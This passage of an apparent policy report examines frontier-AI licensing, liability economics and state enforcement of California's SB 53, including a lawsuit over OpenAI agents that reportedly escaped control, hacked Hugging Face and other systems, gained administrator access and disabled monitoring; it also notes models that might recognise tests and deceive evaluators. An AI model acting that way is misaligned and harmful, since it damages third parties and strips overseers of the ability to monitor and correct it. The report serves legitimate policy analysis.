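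The developer does much of the testing itself, or hires someone to do it. A technical document from 2024, which later became the basis for a national standard, lists 31 risks and requires the developer to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. At least 90% of the model's answers to a random sample of these questions must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions that it shouldn't answer. The application then goes to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and then to the national office.

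The Interim Measures set no deadline for this review. For algorithm filings, a separate and simpler procedure, the regulator has 30 working days once the paperwork is complete. Baidu unveiled its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 and opened it to the general public on 31 August, in the first group of approved services. That gap of more than five months doesn't show how long the review took, because the rules had been in force for only two weeks. By the end of 2024 the regulator had listed 302 services, or about 19 a month. A pre-approval office can evidently handle many applications if it has clear tests and leaves most of the testing to the companies.

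However, the Chinese tests mainly cover what a chatbot says, including political content, discrimination, privacy and intellectual property. A model that is very good at hacking could pass them all. The rules also exempt research and internal use, so a company can train a model of any size and run it in-house without approval. China therefore provides some evidence that pre-approval needn't stop an AI industry from growing, but very little evidence about whether it prevents catastrophes.

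### When rules in advance work better than lawsuits

The law can make people pay afterwards for harm they cause, and the prospect of paying should make them careful. Economists have therefore asked why governments need safety rules at all. The usual starting point is Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), which compares liability and regulation on who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

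He put most of this into a simple model in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983). A company spends *x* on care. The more it spends, the lower the probability *p(x)* of an accident, which would cause harm *h*. Society wants the lowest total of spending on care and expected harm:

*x + p(x) × h*

But a company with assets *y* can't pay more than *y*, and victims successfully sue only with probability *q*. So the company minimises a different total:

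*x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)*

A developer deterred only by the threat of a lawsuit behaves as if the harm were *q × min(h, y)*, where *q* is the chance of a successful suit, *h* is the harm and *y* is the developer's assets. Suppose, to use invented numbers, a disaster would cost $4 trillion, the developer has $1 trillion, and a suit has a 50% chance of success. The developer will take as much care as a $500 billion accident would warrant, which is an eighth of the actual harm.

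Regulation has a different weakness in the model. The regulator can't see how much harm each company might do, so it sets one standard for everyone, based on the average. Safer companies then spend too much on care and more dangerous ones too little. Regulation works better when *q* or *y* is low enough, or when companies are similar enough for one standard to suit them all.

#### Who knows the risk

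This condition mostly favours liability, because the developer knows far more about its model than any official does. But there are only a few frontier developers, so a regulator could study each one instead of relying on an average. The government may also know things that the developer doesn't. For example, an intelligence agency that knew which step had stopped a terrorist group from making a weapon could judge better than the developer whether a model's help with that step mattered. Shavell extends his model to cover this kind of gap in a company's knowledge and finds that companies take even less care if they underestimate the danger.

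#### Whether the developer can pay

Companies often cause harm greater than their assets, as Shavell (2008) notes in *Liability for Accidents*. Such companies, which economists call judgment-proof, take too little care and engage in too much risky activity.

A large AI developer could pay for some of the harms that SB 53 calls catastrophes. Common Dreams cites a reported valuation for Anthropic of nearly $2 trillion, so the company could probably survive paying for $1 billion in damage. But if a pandemic killed 200,000 people and courts valued each life at $10 million, the damages would use up the entire valuation, and the shares would presumably be worth much less by then. Shareholders can lose only what they invested, so everyone else would bear the rest. Common Dreams bases its case for licensing on this point, since insurance, bonds and compensation funds all depend on someone being able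 to pay for the harm afterwards.

#### Whether the developer might escape a suit

Shavell singles out health and environmental risks, where victims may struggle to trace the harm to its source. An AI-assisted attack could be just as hard to trace. Investigators might never learn that the attacker used a model, and if the attacker ran a downloaded copy, the developer would have no logs. The developer could also argue that the attacker was to blame.

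The standard remedy is to raise damages. If only one victim in four can sue successfully, a court can make the company pay four times the harm. This doesn't work when the harm already exceeds the company's assets.

#### Administrative cost

Liability's main practical advantage is that lawsuits cost money only after an accident, whereas a regulator has to be paid every year. This advantage is fairly small for frontier AI because there are so few models. If officials reviewed ten models a year at $20 million each (both figures are invented), the reviews would cost $200 million, about half the annual budget of the board that oversees American auditors. Delays to training or release would probably cost much more.

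Shavell's conditions therefore favour rules set in advance for the largest risks, and less so for accidents that a developer could pay for. He found that combining such rules with liability is usually best unless liability has become very weak. When the two are combined, the regulator can set a lower standard than it would alone, because the threat of lawsuits makes the riskier companies do more than the minimum.

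Shavell's theory supports a standard that a company must meet in order to operate. Supporters of licensing sometimes read it as an argument for prior approval, but a supervisor that inspects often and can shut a company down might enforce such a standard just as well. A further argument for prior approval is that some mistakes are irreversible, which applies most clearly to publishing a model's weights and to a model that could escape control.

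### What a 90-day review would cost

An example with invented numbers shows what the argument about delay depends on. Suppose that:

- developers submit ten frontier models a year
- each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $500 billion catastrophe if released without review
- a review would catch half of those cases
- each new model is worth $10 million a day to society more than the one it replaces
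- officials wrongly refuse 5% of models, which then come out a year later

The expected harm from ten unreviewed models is $5 billion, and the reviews prevent $2.5 billion of it. A 90-day wait costs $900 million per model, or $9 billion for all ten. The wrong refusals cost another $1.8 billion.

| Length of review | Chance of catastrophe per model | Harm prevented | Cost of delay | Cost of wrong refusals | Net result |
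|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 1 in 1,000 | $2.5bn | $9.0bn | $1.8bn | −$8.3bn |
| 30 days | 1 in 1,000 | $2.5bn | $3.0bn | $1.8bn | −$2.3bn |
| 90 days | 1 in 200 | $12.5bn | $9.0bn | $1.8bn | +$1.7bn |
| 30 days | 1 in 200 | $12.5bn | $3.0bn | $1.8bn | +$7.7bn |

On these numbers, a 90-day review is worthwhile if each model has at least about a 1 in 230 chance of causing a catastrophe, and a 30-day review if the chance is at least about 1 in 520. Informed people's estimates of the real probability differ by far more than these two figures do, which helps explain why they disagree about licensing. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, according to Common Dreams, although he meant AI as a whole and not a single release. Others think the risk from any current model is close to zero.

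The quality of the review matters as much as its length. If officials caught only one dangerous model in ten, the 90-day review would be worthwhile only if the risk were above 1 in 50. The example also treats a $500 billion disaster as 500 times worse than a $1 billion one, but many people would pay extra to avoid a disaster that a society can't recover from.

A 90-day review would last longer than a leading AI model typically stays ahead. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found in 2026 that the top model on its capability index held the lead for a median of about seven weeks. A developer could submit the best model in the world for review, and one or two better models could be released before it was approved.

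The delay would be less damaging if every rival faced the same wait for approval, since their models would all come out later in roughly the same order. Foreign developers wouldn't have to wait unless the law also kept their unapproved models out of the country. A model can also remain useful and profitable long after it loses the lead.

Developers could shorten the delay by letting officials test early versions, so that the review overlapped with the company's own testing. The agency would also need a rule about updates. A developer might put off fixing a security flaw if every change required a new 90-day review, but if no change did, it could get a harmless version approved and then make it more capable without another review. A fast track for small changes therefore seems unavoidable, though companies would constantly dispute which changes count as small.

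### Nobody agrees on what a safe model is

A licensing agency needs a standard to check the model against. In the 2024 paper *An FDA for AI?*, Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist known for his work on the FDA, and Carson Ezell argued that a simple version of drug-style approval fits frontier AI poorly. Unlike a pill, a model changes with fine-tuning and with the tools that users attach to it. No one can yet reliably estimate the probability of many of the harms, either.

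Under Tutt's example of a standard for self-driving cars, a company would have to show, with 95% confidence, that its system causes fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, the American rate in 2012. It could do this by driving the system about 265 million miles without a fatal accident. That is expensive, but the target is definite because it is based on how well people drive. There is no similar record for AI catastrophes on which to base a target. By the same arithmetic, showing that a model has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a year would take about 3,000 years of use without one.

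Evaluators therefore test for dangerous abilities and try to infer the risk, but, as with audits, a clean result can't prove that a model is safe. Anderljung and colleagues wrote in 2023 that evaluation methods were at an early stage, and that a good assessment should check, among other things, whether a model can deceive evaluators. Approval based on test results would be most dangerous for a model that can recognise a test and behave well during it.

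One reply is that the standards will come only after an agency demands evidence. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) cites the law professor Amy Kapczynski's argument that people didn't know much about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. Drug companies did the research because they couldn't sell their drugs without it. AI developers face no such requirement, and AI Now, a research group critical of the industry, thinks large ones treat fines as a budget item. This is a good argument for making developers produce evidence, but it is weaker on what officials should do in the early years, when they would be approving and refusing models on evidence they knew was poor.

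Supporters also accept that some work has to come first. *Certified Safe* (2024) calls for earnest consideration of approval regulation for frontier AI. It lists three urgent priorities for making such regulation possible and four more steps that governments should seriously pursue before applying it. It also notes that the FDA had approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI by May 2024. Those devices have a specific medical purpose they can be measured against.

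Immature standards are a much bigger problem for a release licence than for the other two. Officials already know how to check whether a company has secured its servers, separated its test systems from the internet and given someone the authority to stop a run. A government could make these a condition of training large models now and add a pass mark for releases once the tests are reliable enough. The risk is that the early rules would be hard to change. Anderljung and colleagues warn about this and want regular technical updates.

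### Incumbents, capture and free speech

When Sam Altman proposed a federal licensing agency at a Senate hearing in May 2023, many people suspected that OpenAI wanted to keep competitors out. A large company can spread the cost of an application over billions in revenue and keep selling its approved models while a newcomer waits for approval. The R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"* treats such ideas as part of an "onslaught" of regulation. Anderljung and colleagues, who support licensing, concede that regulation can strengthen incumbents and suggest subsidies for smaller developers.

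The objection that licensing keeps out newcomers is strongest if the licence covers ordinary AI products. A newcomer at the frontier already needs billions of dollars for computing, so an application would add little to its costs. Waiting for approval would be harder, because a startup with one model has no other income in the meantime. An agency could give first-time applicants priority, or let them release a model to a limited number of customers during the review.

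Capture of an approval agency can take the form of "check-box certification", which the AI Now Institute's *Why an independent agency and why the FDA* warns about. This is where companies learn how to complete the form and the agency comes to treat a complete form as proof that the product is safe. The public would then trust the model more than it should because the government had approved it.

An approval agency can also be too cautious. People would blame an official for approving a model that went on to kill people, but few would notice if a good model came out six months late, so an official who wants to avoid blame will ask for more tests. Which of these pressures is stronger probably depends on politics. In September 2026 President Trump called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN. An agency answerable to him would probably refuse few models.

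In the United States, developers would also argue that a licence restricts speech in advance, which courts usually dislike. Malgieri and Pasquale compare it to a parade permit, which balances the marchers' rights against safe streets. They also cite a 2021 Illinois case about the facial recognition company Clearview AI, where the court applied only intermediate scrutiny to a privacy law. The parade comparison seems reasonable for a company that sells access to a model. It is less convincing for a researcher who wants to publish a model's weights, because a city usually can't refuse a parade permit on the grounds that people might learn something dangerous from the marchers.

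### Danger before release

A release licence would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, since OpenAI's agents carried it out during a test. Anderljung and colleagues had already given similar reasons for licensing development as well. Before release, a thief can steal a model, and staff and contractors use it for months. Some models may never be released, because the developer would rather use them to invent things it can sell.

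A release licence might make this worse. During a 90-day review, the company would probably be using the model to help build the next one. The public would have an older model while the company worked with one that was one or two generations ahead, which outsiders would know little about. Testing could also be dangerous if the reviewers gave a capable model hacking tasks in an environment that was less secure than they thought.

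A training licence covers this period, but officials would have to decide whether to grant it before anyone knew what the model could do. Anderljung and colleagues hope researchers will find ways to predict dangerous abilities from a model's data, algorithms and computing power. Until that is possible, they suggest testing copies that the developer saves part-way through training, which can take several months. A licence could allow training to continue after each round of tests only if they found nothing alarming. It could also set conditions for internal use, such as limits on which systems the model can reach.

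Such a licence would in practice include supervision, because officials would have to visit data centres and read test results during training. The agency would also have to find developers that hadn't applied. A company that trained a model in secret would be breaking the law from the first day, which is a clearer violation than anything in SB 53.

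## Can attorneys general detect and deter violations?

Before a developer pays anything under SB 53, California's attorney general has to learn that it broke the law, get hold of the evidence and persuade a court. Attorneys general had little experience of doing this to AI companies until recently. These are the main actions they had announced by the end of November 2026:

| Date | State | Company | Subject | Action |
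|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Texas | Pieces Technologies | Accuracy claims for hospital software | Settlement |
| January 2026 | Kentucky | Character.AI | Chatbots' effects on children | Lawsuit |
| January 2026 | California | xAI | Sexual images made with Grok without consent | Investigation |
| June 2026 | Florida | OpenAI and Sam Altman | ChatGPT's effects on users and the public | Lawsuit |
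| October 2026 | Eight states | OpenAI | ChatGPT's effects on users | Lawsuits |
| November 2026 | California | OpenAI | Cyberattacks by AI agents | Lawsuit |

There may be other investigations, since offices often don't announce them. Attorney General Rob Bonta has said his team is "looking very closely" at Anthropic as well as OpenAI, as Cheng (2026) reported in *Rob Bonta*.

Only the last case is mainly about a developer losing control of its models, a danger that frontier safety laws address. Even that case doesn't appear to be based on one of those laws.

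### A tip or an incident

An attorney general has no inspectors inside AI companies, so a case usually starts when someone else, such as an employee, a victim, a journalist or the developer itself, notices a possible violation. At this stage the office can read public information and invite people to come forward, but nobody has to answer its questions.

The break-in at Hugging Face came to light because it had a victim. According to the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI claims it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. If so, OpenAI's own monitoring missed an attack that hundreds of its agents carried out over about two and a half days. A stricter reporting duty wouldn't have helped during that time, because OpenAI couldn't have reported an attack it hadn't noticed.

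OpenAI and other developers have since disclosed more breakouts, often weeks or months after they happened. They disclosed some only after independent researchers had found them, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*.

Many breaches of a safety plan have no victim to report them. If a developer skips a biological weapons test and the model turns out to be harmless, nobody outside the company has reason to suspect the breach, so the state would have to hear about it from one of the few employees who knew. SB 53 protects those employees from punishment, but California alleges that OpenAI discouraged its staff from speaking up about safety, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*.

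Attorneys general can move fairly quickly once an incident is public. A coalition of them demanded more information from OpenAI about the attack, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Bonta had opened a formal investigation by early September, within two months of the attack.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

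Outsiders can also find a possible breach by reading a developer's own documents. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. It was the first model OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework, the company's plan for handling dangerous capabilities. Within days, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by not following the framework.

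The disputed clause was about misalignment, where a model acts against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving the people who oversee it. The framework called for safeguards against misalignment before the company used a model with High cyber capability widely in-house.

The Midas Project read this to mean that being High in cybersecurity was enough to require the safeguards for a model. OpenAI said that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require the safeguards only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. It told Fortune that it was confident it had complied with SB 53.

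The Midas Project replied that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked this autonomy, since a less advanced OpenAI model already led tests of autonomous work. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that had backed SB 53, said the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. His reading seems more natural, because a reader would expect any second condition to appear in the clause.

A court might still side with OpenAI, because SB 53 has no rule on how to interpret an unclear framework and judges tend to give a defendant the benefit of the doubt when a statute imposes a penalty. But judges also often read an ambiguous contract against whoever wrote it, which would favour the Midas Project.

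The attorney general's office told Fortune that it couldn't confirm or deny an investigation, and it has apparently announced no outcome since. The office may have agreed with OpenAI, lacked evidence or never investigated.

The best argument for letting developers write their own plans was that the state could simply compare what a developer promised with what it did. In this case, the two sides disagreed about what OpenAI had promised, and only OpenAI knew what it had meant. A developer in this position can rewrite the disputed clause to match its own reading. It may also decide that writing vaguer clauses in future is safest.

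### The subpoena

Attorney General Bonta served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena at the end of September 2026. His office's announcement describes a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks involving the company's models (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

An attorney general can subpoena material that SB 53 doesn't require companies to publish, such as test logs, internal messages and drafts of safety reports. If a company refuses, the attorney general can ask a court to order it to comply. But the company can object that a request is too broad or covers confidential legal advice, and the attorney general may see very little while a judge considers the objections.

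California alleges that OpenAI responded to its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", some "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. According to the complaint, quoted by Johnson (2026) in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, those messages described only selected incidents, and in general terms. The state also alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

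OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office. No court has tested either account. The state sued about seven weeks after the September subpoena, which isn't long to collect and review records of dozens of incidents. But OpenAI had been studying its agents' behaviour since July, so it presumably had records it could provide besides blog posts.

The inquiry produced at least one important fact, OpenAI's count of more than 80 losses of control. According to NPR, California says this is more than the company had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. SB 53's narrow definition of a critical safety incident may not have covered most of them.

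An attorney general can therefore get information that published plans and reports leave out. But the office knew what to ask about because the attack on Hugging Face was already in the news.

### California's complaint

The state has stronger tools once it files a lawsuit. It can question executives under oath and demand documents under a judge's supervision, and the judge can punish a party that hides evidence.

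The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, the foundation's for-profit arm. California alleges that OpenAI knew its models could take destructive and deceptive actions to complete a task, and that it deliberately left safeguards out of the versions it experimented with. OpenAI had assured the public that it ran these experiments under strict control and constant oversight. The state also alleges that the company ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the attack, that agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources.

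The state also describes attacks that became known later. The alleged targets include databases of widely used code, public information websites and foreign government databases that hold health information. Some agents allegedly obtained administrator access to critical systems inside OpenAI. The state cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, the Associated Press reported.

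#### SB 53 is missing from the title page

The complaint's title page cites two laws, the Unfair Competition Law and a section of the Civil Code on public nuisance. It doesn't cite SB 53, and the state's opening allegations don't mention it either.

California could still rely on SB 53 indirectly. Its Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful business practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones, so the state can use it to sue over a breach of another statute. But California doesn't appear to be seeking the penalty set by SB 53 itself.

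This is a little surprising, because some of the allegations closely resemble SB 53 violations. The state alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its internal policies and made misleading statements about its safeguards. But to win under SB 53, the state would have to show that the policies were part of OpenAI's published framework, or that the statements concerned catastrophic risk as the law defines it. OpenAI would probably dispute what the framework meant, as it did over GPT-5.3-Codex.

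Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state can win by showing that OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive the public. Courts have decades of experience with that test. This older law also provides for injunctions.

Because California is relying on an older law, a victory might do little to clarify SB 53. Developers still wouldn't know how a court would read an ambiguous framework or count violations of it. Nearly a year after SB 53 took effect, the state has apparently announced no penalties under it. If the older law is enough, that would weaken the argument that California needed SB 53 to punish this kind of conduct, though SB 53's disclosure rules could still help the state detect it.

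#### What California has to prove

The nuisance claim looks harder than the claim about misleading statements. According to Reuters, the state accuses OpenAI of impeding Californians' use of property by disrupting local organisations and services. The state will have to connect the attacks, some of which hit foreign systems, to harm or danger in California.

The two sides will probably also argue about whether OpenAI should have seen the attack coming. California calls it "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI was testing models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with flaws. OpenAI called the incident unprecedented, and so did Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, in an interview, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Both descriptions could be accurate, because a company can foresee a kind of accident that has never happened.

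California wants a court order requiring OpenAI to stop breaking the law and to test its models safely. Some news reports, including *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026), say the state is seeking damages. The complaint's title instead lists abatement (removing the nuisance), an injunction, civil penalties and other equitable relief.

OpenAI says it has published a detailed technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA. Its complaint that California has singled it out has some basis, since Anthropic and Meta have also reported unauthorised hacking by their systems. That is a weak defence by itself, but it could help OpenAI argue that its precautions were normal for the industry.

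### Court orders and settlements

An attorney general can't order a developer to change a safeguard. A judge has to do it, or the company has to agree.

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The ten counts include negligence, public nuisance and deceptive trade practices, and the state wants penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The case may show how far a judge will go in allowing such claims against an AI company. The state alleges that OpenAI put speed to market ahead of users' safety and disregarded experts' warnings, according to his office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier files first nation state led lawsuit against OpenAI*. Uthmeier had already opened a criminal investigation in April, ABA Journal's *Florida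 AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* reports.

Florida has also filed a motion to bar new models that lack third-party safeguards, but there seems to be no ruling yet. If the judge grants it, the court would be creating an outside check on a frontier developer, which Illinois passed a statute to do. The judge would have to decide who was qualified to provide the safeguards and how good they had to be, without a specialist agency or a legislated standard.

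Eight states, some with Republican attorneys general and some with Democratic ones, sued OpenAI in October in courts across the country. They allege that ChatGPT coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it. The suits could make chatbots safer for users, but they have little to do with biological weapons or models that escape.

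Many cases end in a settlement, which can be modest. Pieces Technologies sold Texas hospitals software that summarised patients' records, and advertised a rate of serious errors below 1 in 100,000. Texas alleged that the rate was probably inaccurate. The company denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty, but agreed to explain the accuracy figures in its advertising and tell customers about the software's risks.

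#### OpenAI's 2025 restructuring

California had much more bargaining power when OpenAI wanted to restructure in 2025. A charity controlled the company, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charities' assets, so OpenAI needed him not to oppose its plans. In return he got a binding agreement with security commitments, including an internal committee that reviews each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays Politico's reporting. The committee can stop a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.

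SB 53 doesn't require any developer to have a committee with that power. But the agreement binds only OpenAI, and Bonta couldn't have demanded the same from Google or Meta, because no charity controls them. The committee's members also sit on the board of OpenAI's foundation, so this is still a form of self-supervision. The arrangement didn't prevent the attack on Hugging Face less than nine months later.

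#### Slow cases

The technology may be out of date before a court case about it ends. Local governments in California began a public nuisance case against lead paint manufacturers in 2000 and settled it for $305 million in 2019. A judge can issue a temporary injunction much sooner, but the state has to persuade the judge before it has gathered all the evidence.

### How large does a penalty have to be?

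A company that cares only about money will break a rule if it expects to gain more than it loses. The threat of a sanction deters it when:

*p × s > g*

Here *p* is the chance that the company suffers the sanction, *s* is the sanction's cost to the company and *g* is what the company gains from the breach.

In August 2026, press reports put OpenAI's revenue at more than $40 billion a year. At that rate, the company takes in $1 million, the maximum penalty under SB 53, about every 13 minutes.

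A $1 million penalty is probably enough to deter a developer from failing to publish a framework, since the developer would gain little and everyone could see the omission. The same penalty may not deter a hidden breach that speeds up a release, because the developer could gain more and the breach is harder to detect.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that skipping a safety test lets a developer release a model ten days early, and each day is worth $10 million to it. The gain is $100 million. Even if the state were certain to catch it, a single maximum penalty would cost the developer only 1% of that. If the chance of a sanction is 20%, the possible sanctions compare like this:

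| Sanction | Cost if imposed | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| One maximum SB 53 penalty | $1m | $0.2m |
| 100 maximum SB 53 penalties | $100m | $20m |
| 200,000 violations at $2,500 each | $500m | $100m |
| Surrender of the gain | $100m | $20m |
| A 60-day halt costing $10m a day | $600m | $120m |

#### Counting violations

SB 53 doesn't specify how to count violations. The Unfair Competition Law has a much smaller maximum penalty per violation, but courts have sometimes counted violations in the hundreds of thousands. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, based on about 240,000 violations of the Unfair Competition Law and the False Advertising Law at $1,250 each.

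A company like OpenAI, with hundreds of millions of users, could face a far larger total penalty if a court counted every person who saw a misleading safety claim. But judges have discretion over the amount, and the Constitution forbids excessive fines. Counting violations per person also works better for misleading statements than for a test that the developer skipped in private.

#### Taking away the profit

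Making a company surrender its profits from a violation only returns it to where it started, and only if the state catches it. If the state also imposes a penalty, the violation is deterred when *p × (s + g) > g*, where *p* is the chance of a sanction, *s* is the penalty and *g* is the company's gain. At a 20% chance of a sanction, the penalty would still have to exceed $400 million to deter a breach that gains the company $100 million. The state would also have to work out how much of a model's profit came from the violation.

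#### Stopping the work

In this example, only a long halt would clearly deter the developer by itself. An injunction can deter because it costs a larger business more. California's request for an order on how OpenAI tests its models could therefore matter more to the company than the penalties. But an order to take reasonable precautions would cost OpenAI much less than an order to stop testing until an outside expert was satisfied.

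#### Reputation and personal liability

Bad publicity might cost a developer more than any penalty a court could impose. If a company is worth $1 trillion, a 0.1% fall in its value costs shareholders $1 billion.

Research on other industries gives some reason to doubt that reputational damage would add much to the deterrent effect of legal penalties. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that offenders lost about as much market value as they paid in legal penalties, so there was little sign of an additional loss from reputational damage. Customers seem more likely to punish a company for cheating them than for harming other people, and most victims of an AI catastrophe would not be the company's customers.

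OpenAI responded to public pressure before California sued. On 16 September it published a framework for disclosing incidents, in which it promised to err on the side of transparency. But Bonta's investigation had already begun, so the threat of enforcement may have contributed.

Executives may also worry more about their own money than about the company's, and SB 53's penalty applies only to the developer. The Florida Attorney General's Office, however, wants to hold Altman personally liable for harm to Floridians. If courts allow such claims, even a fairly small chance of losing one could affect how a manager treats a safety deadline.

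### Staff, elections and cure periods

California's complaint lists eight lawyers besides Bonta. OpenAI can afford many more, and it employs the people who built the systems in question. The state can hire technical experts, but it has to find some who don't work for a frontier developer. A few large cases could occupy the state's lawyers for years, and other developers might reasonably conclude that they were unlikely to be sued next.

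Most state attorneys general also have to win elections. This can help enforcement, since an elected official has a reason to take on an unpopular company when a federal regulator won't. But it favours cases that voters can understand. A lawsuit over a teenager's death will attract more attention than one over a missing evaluation, even if the missing evaluation concerns a much bigger risk. Florida sued five months before an election for attorney general. California sued 13 days after the election, so its timing is harder to explain as a bid for votes.

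California's attorney general also faces pressure not to enforce the law. The state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, according to an August report cited by the L.A. Times, and half of it was linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. The money has helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta sued anyway, but a future attorney general might hesitate to ask a court to halt work at one of those companies.

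Some laws give companies time to fix a violation before they face a penalty. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect in January 2026 and mostly forbids intentional misuse of AI, gives them 60 days after the attorney general notifies them. A company that fixes the violation in that time and explains in writing how it did so pays no penalty.

A cure period makes sense for a missing document or an honest misunderstanding, but it can reduce the expected penalty for a deliberate breach to zero, however likely the state is to notice. A developer could skip a test, release the model early and run the test only if the state complained. Running the test late wouldn't undo an attack that had already happened or recall weights the developer had published. SB 53 has no cure period, so it is tougher than the Texas law in this respect.

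### Using a company's disclosures against it

California's case depends heavily on what OpenAI has disclosed. The state cites the company's count of more than 80 losses of control, its report that agents had disabled monitoring, and its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Other developers will have noticed, and their lawyers may advise them to investigate less, write less down and report only what the law requires.

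*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, 1994) explains how a lower penalty can encourage violators to report themselves. A company that hides a breach can expect to pay, on average, the penalty multiplied by the chance of discovery. If the state charges slightly less than that amount when a company reports itself, reporting costs the company less than hiding the breach.

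Suppose the state would discover one hidden breach in ten and impose a $50 million penalty. A company that hides a breach then expects to lose $5 million. If the penalty for a reported breach is also $50 million, a company that cares only about money will say nothing. If it is $4.9 million, the company should report. This discount barely weakens deterrence, because the company still expects to pay almost as much for the breach. The state also saves the cost of finding the breaches that companies report, and companies that dislike risk get certainty.

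The discount has to be large when the chance of discovery is small, as it probably is for most breaches inside an AI company. A large discount could be hard to defend in public. An attorney general who accepted $4.9 million from a developer for a $50 million violation would have to explain why the developer paid so little.

The theory also assumes that a company knows about its breach. For AI, the state needs developers to look for problems as well as report them. A developer with weak monitoring has less to report, so a policy that punishes every breach a developer discovers could discourage it from looking.

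SB 53 gives developers only some incentive to report safety problems. It penalizes them for failing to report a critical safety incident, but most near misses don't count as one, and a developer that volunteers information about them isn't guaranteed a lower penalty. The Texas act is more generous, giving a company a defence if it discovers a violation through its own testing. That may go too far, because the company doesn't seem to have to tell the state what it found.

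California could reply that it is suing OpenAI over both its conduct and its secrecy, and that it would have treated a franker company more leniently. Such leniency would be a good policy, but developers can't rely on it unless the attorney general's office publicly commits to it. A written policy on how much credit a company gets for reporting early and answering questions fully would help, and wouldn't require a new law.

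### What happened when only the state could sue

Texas and Illinois have both required companies to get consent before collecting biometric data, such as fingerprints and face scans, for more than 15 years. Only the attorney general can enforce the Texas law, whereas people in Illinois can sue companies themselves.

| | Texas | Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | 2009 | 2008 |
| Who can sue | The attorney general | The people affected |
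| Amount per violation | Up to $25,000 | $1,000 if negligent, $5,000 if intentional or reckless |
| Suit against Facebook | 2022 | 2015 |
| Facebook's settlement | $1.4 billion in 2024 | $650 million in 2021 |

Texas brought its first case under the law in February 2022, against Facebook's parent company, Meta. By then the Illinois plaintiffs had won their settlement, and Facebook had announced that it was shutting down its facial recognition system. Texas got more money, but the private plaintiffs sued seven years earlier, while the company was still scanning people's faces. Texas later obtained another $1.375 billion from Google in a settlement that also covered other privacy claims.

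The Texas settlements show that an attorney general can win very large sums from a technology company, even if $1.4 billion was only about three days of Meta's revenue in 2024. But for 13 years companies had little reason to fear the law. A developer considering a breach of SB 53 might expect enforcement to be similarly slow.

Private enforcement exposed companies in Illinois to a much greater risk of penalties out of proportion to the harm than companies in Texas faced. Illinois residents have sued many ordinary employers for using fingerprint scanners to record working hours. In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that a company could violate the law every time it scanned a worker's finger, and the restaurant chain White Castle estimated that it might owe more than $17 billion. The legislature changed the law the following year to limit each person to one recovery.

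Private suits would also work less well under SB 53. People usually know when their employer has scanned their fingerprints, but they can't tell when a developer has skipped a safety test, and it's hard to say whom the developer has wronged by skipping it. People hurt by a model can often sue under ordinary law. OpenAI faces more than 30 suits over a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, according to Reuters.

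The Clean Water Act lets citizens with a stake in the matter sue a polluter after giving 60 days' notice, unless the government is already pursuing the case. Any penalty goes to the government. A similar rule in SB 53 could let safety groups ask a judge to enforce a published framework without encouraging large damages claims. Under such a rule, The Midas Project could have asked a court what OpenAI's clause meant, even if the attorney general did not want to take the case.

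## Do companies certify themselves truthfully? Product safety, security and employment rules

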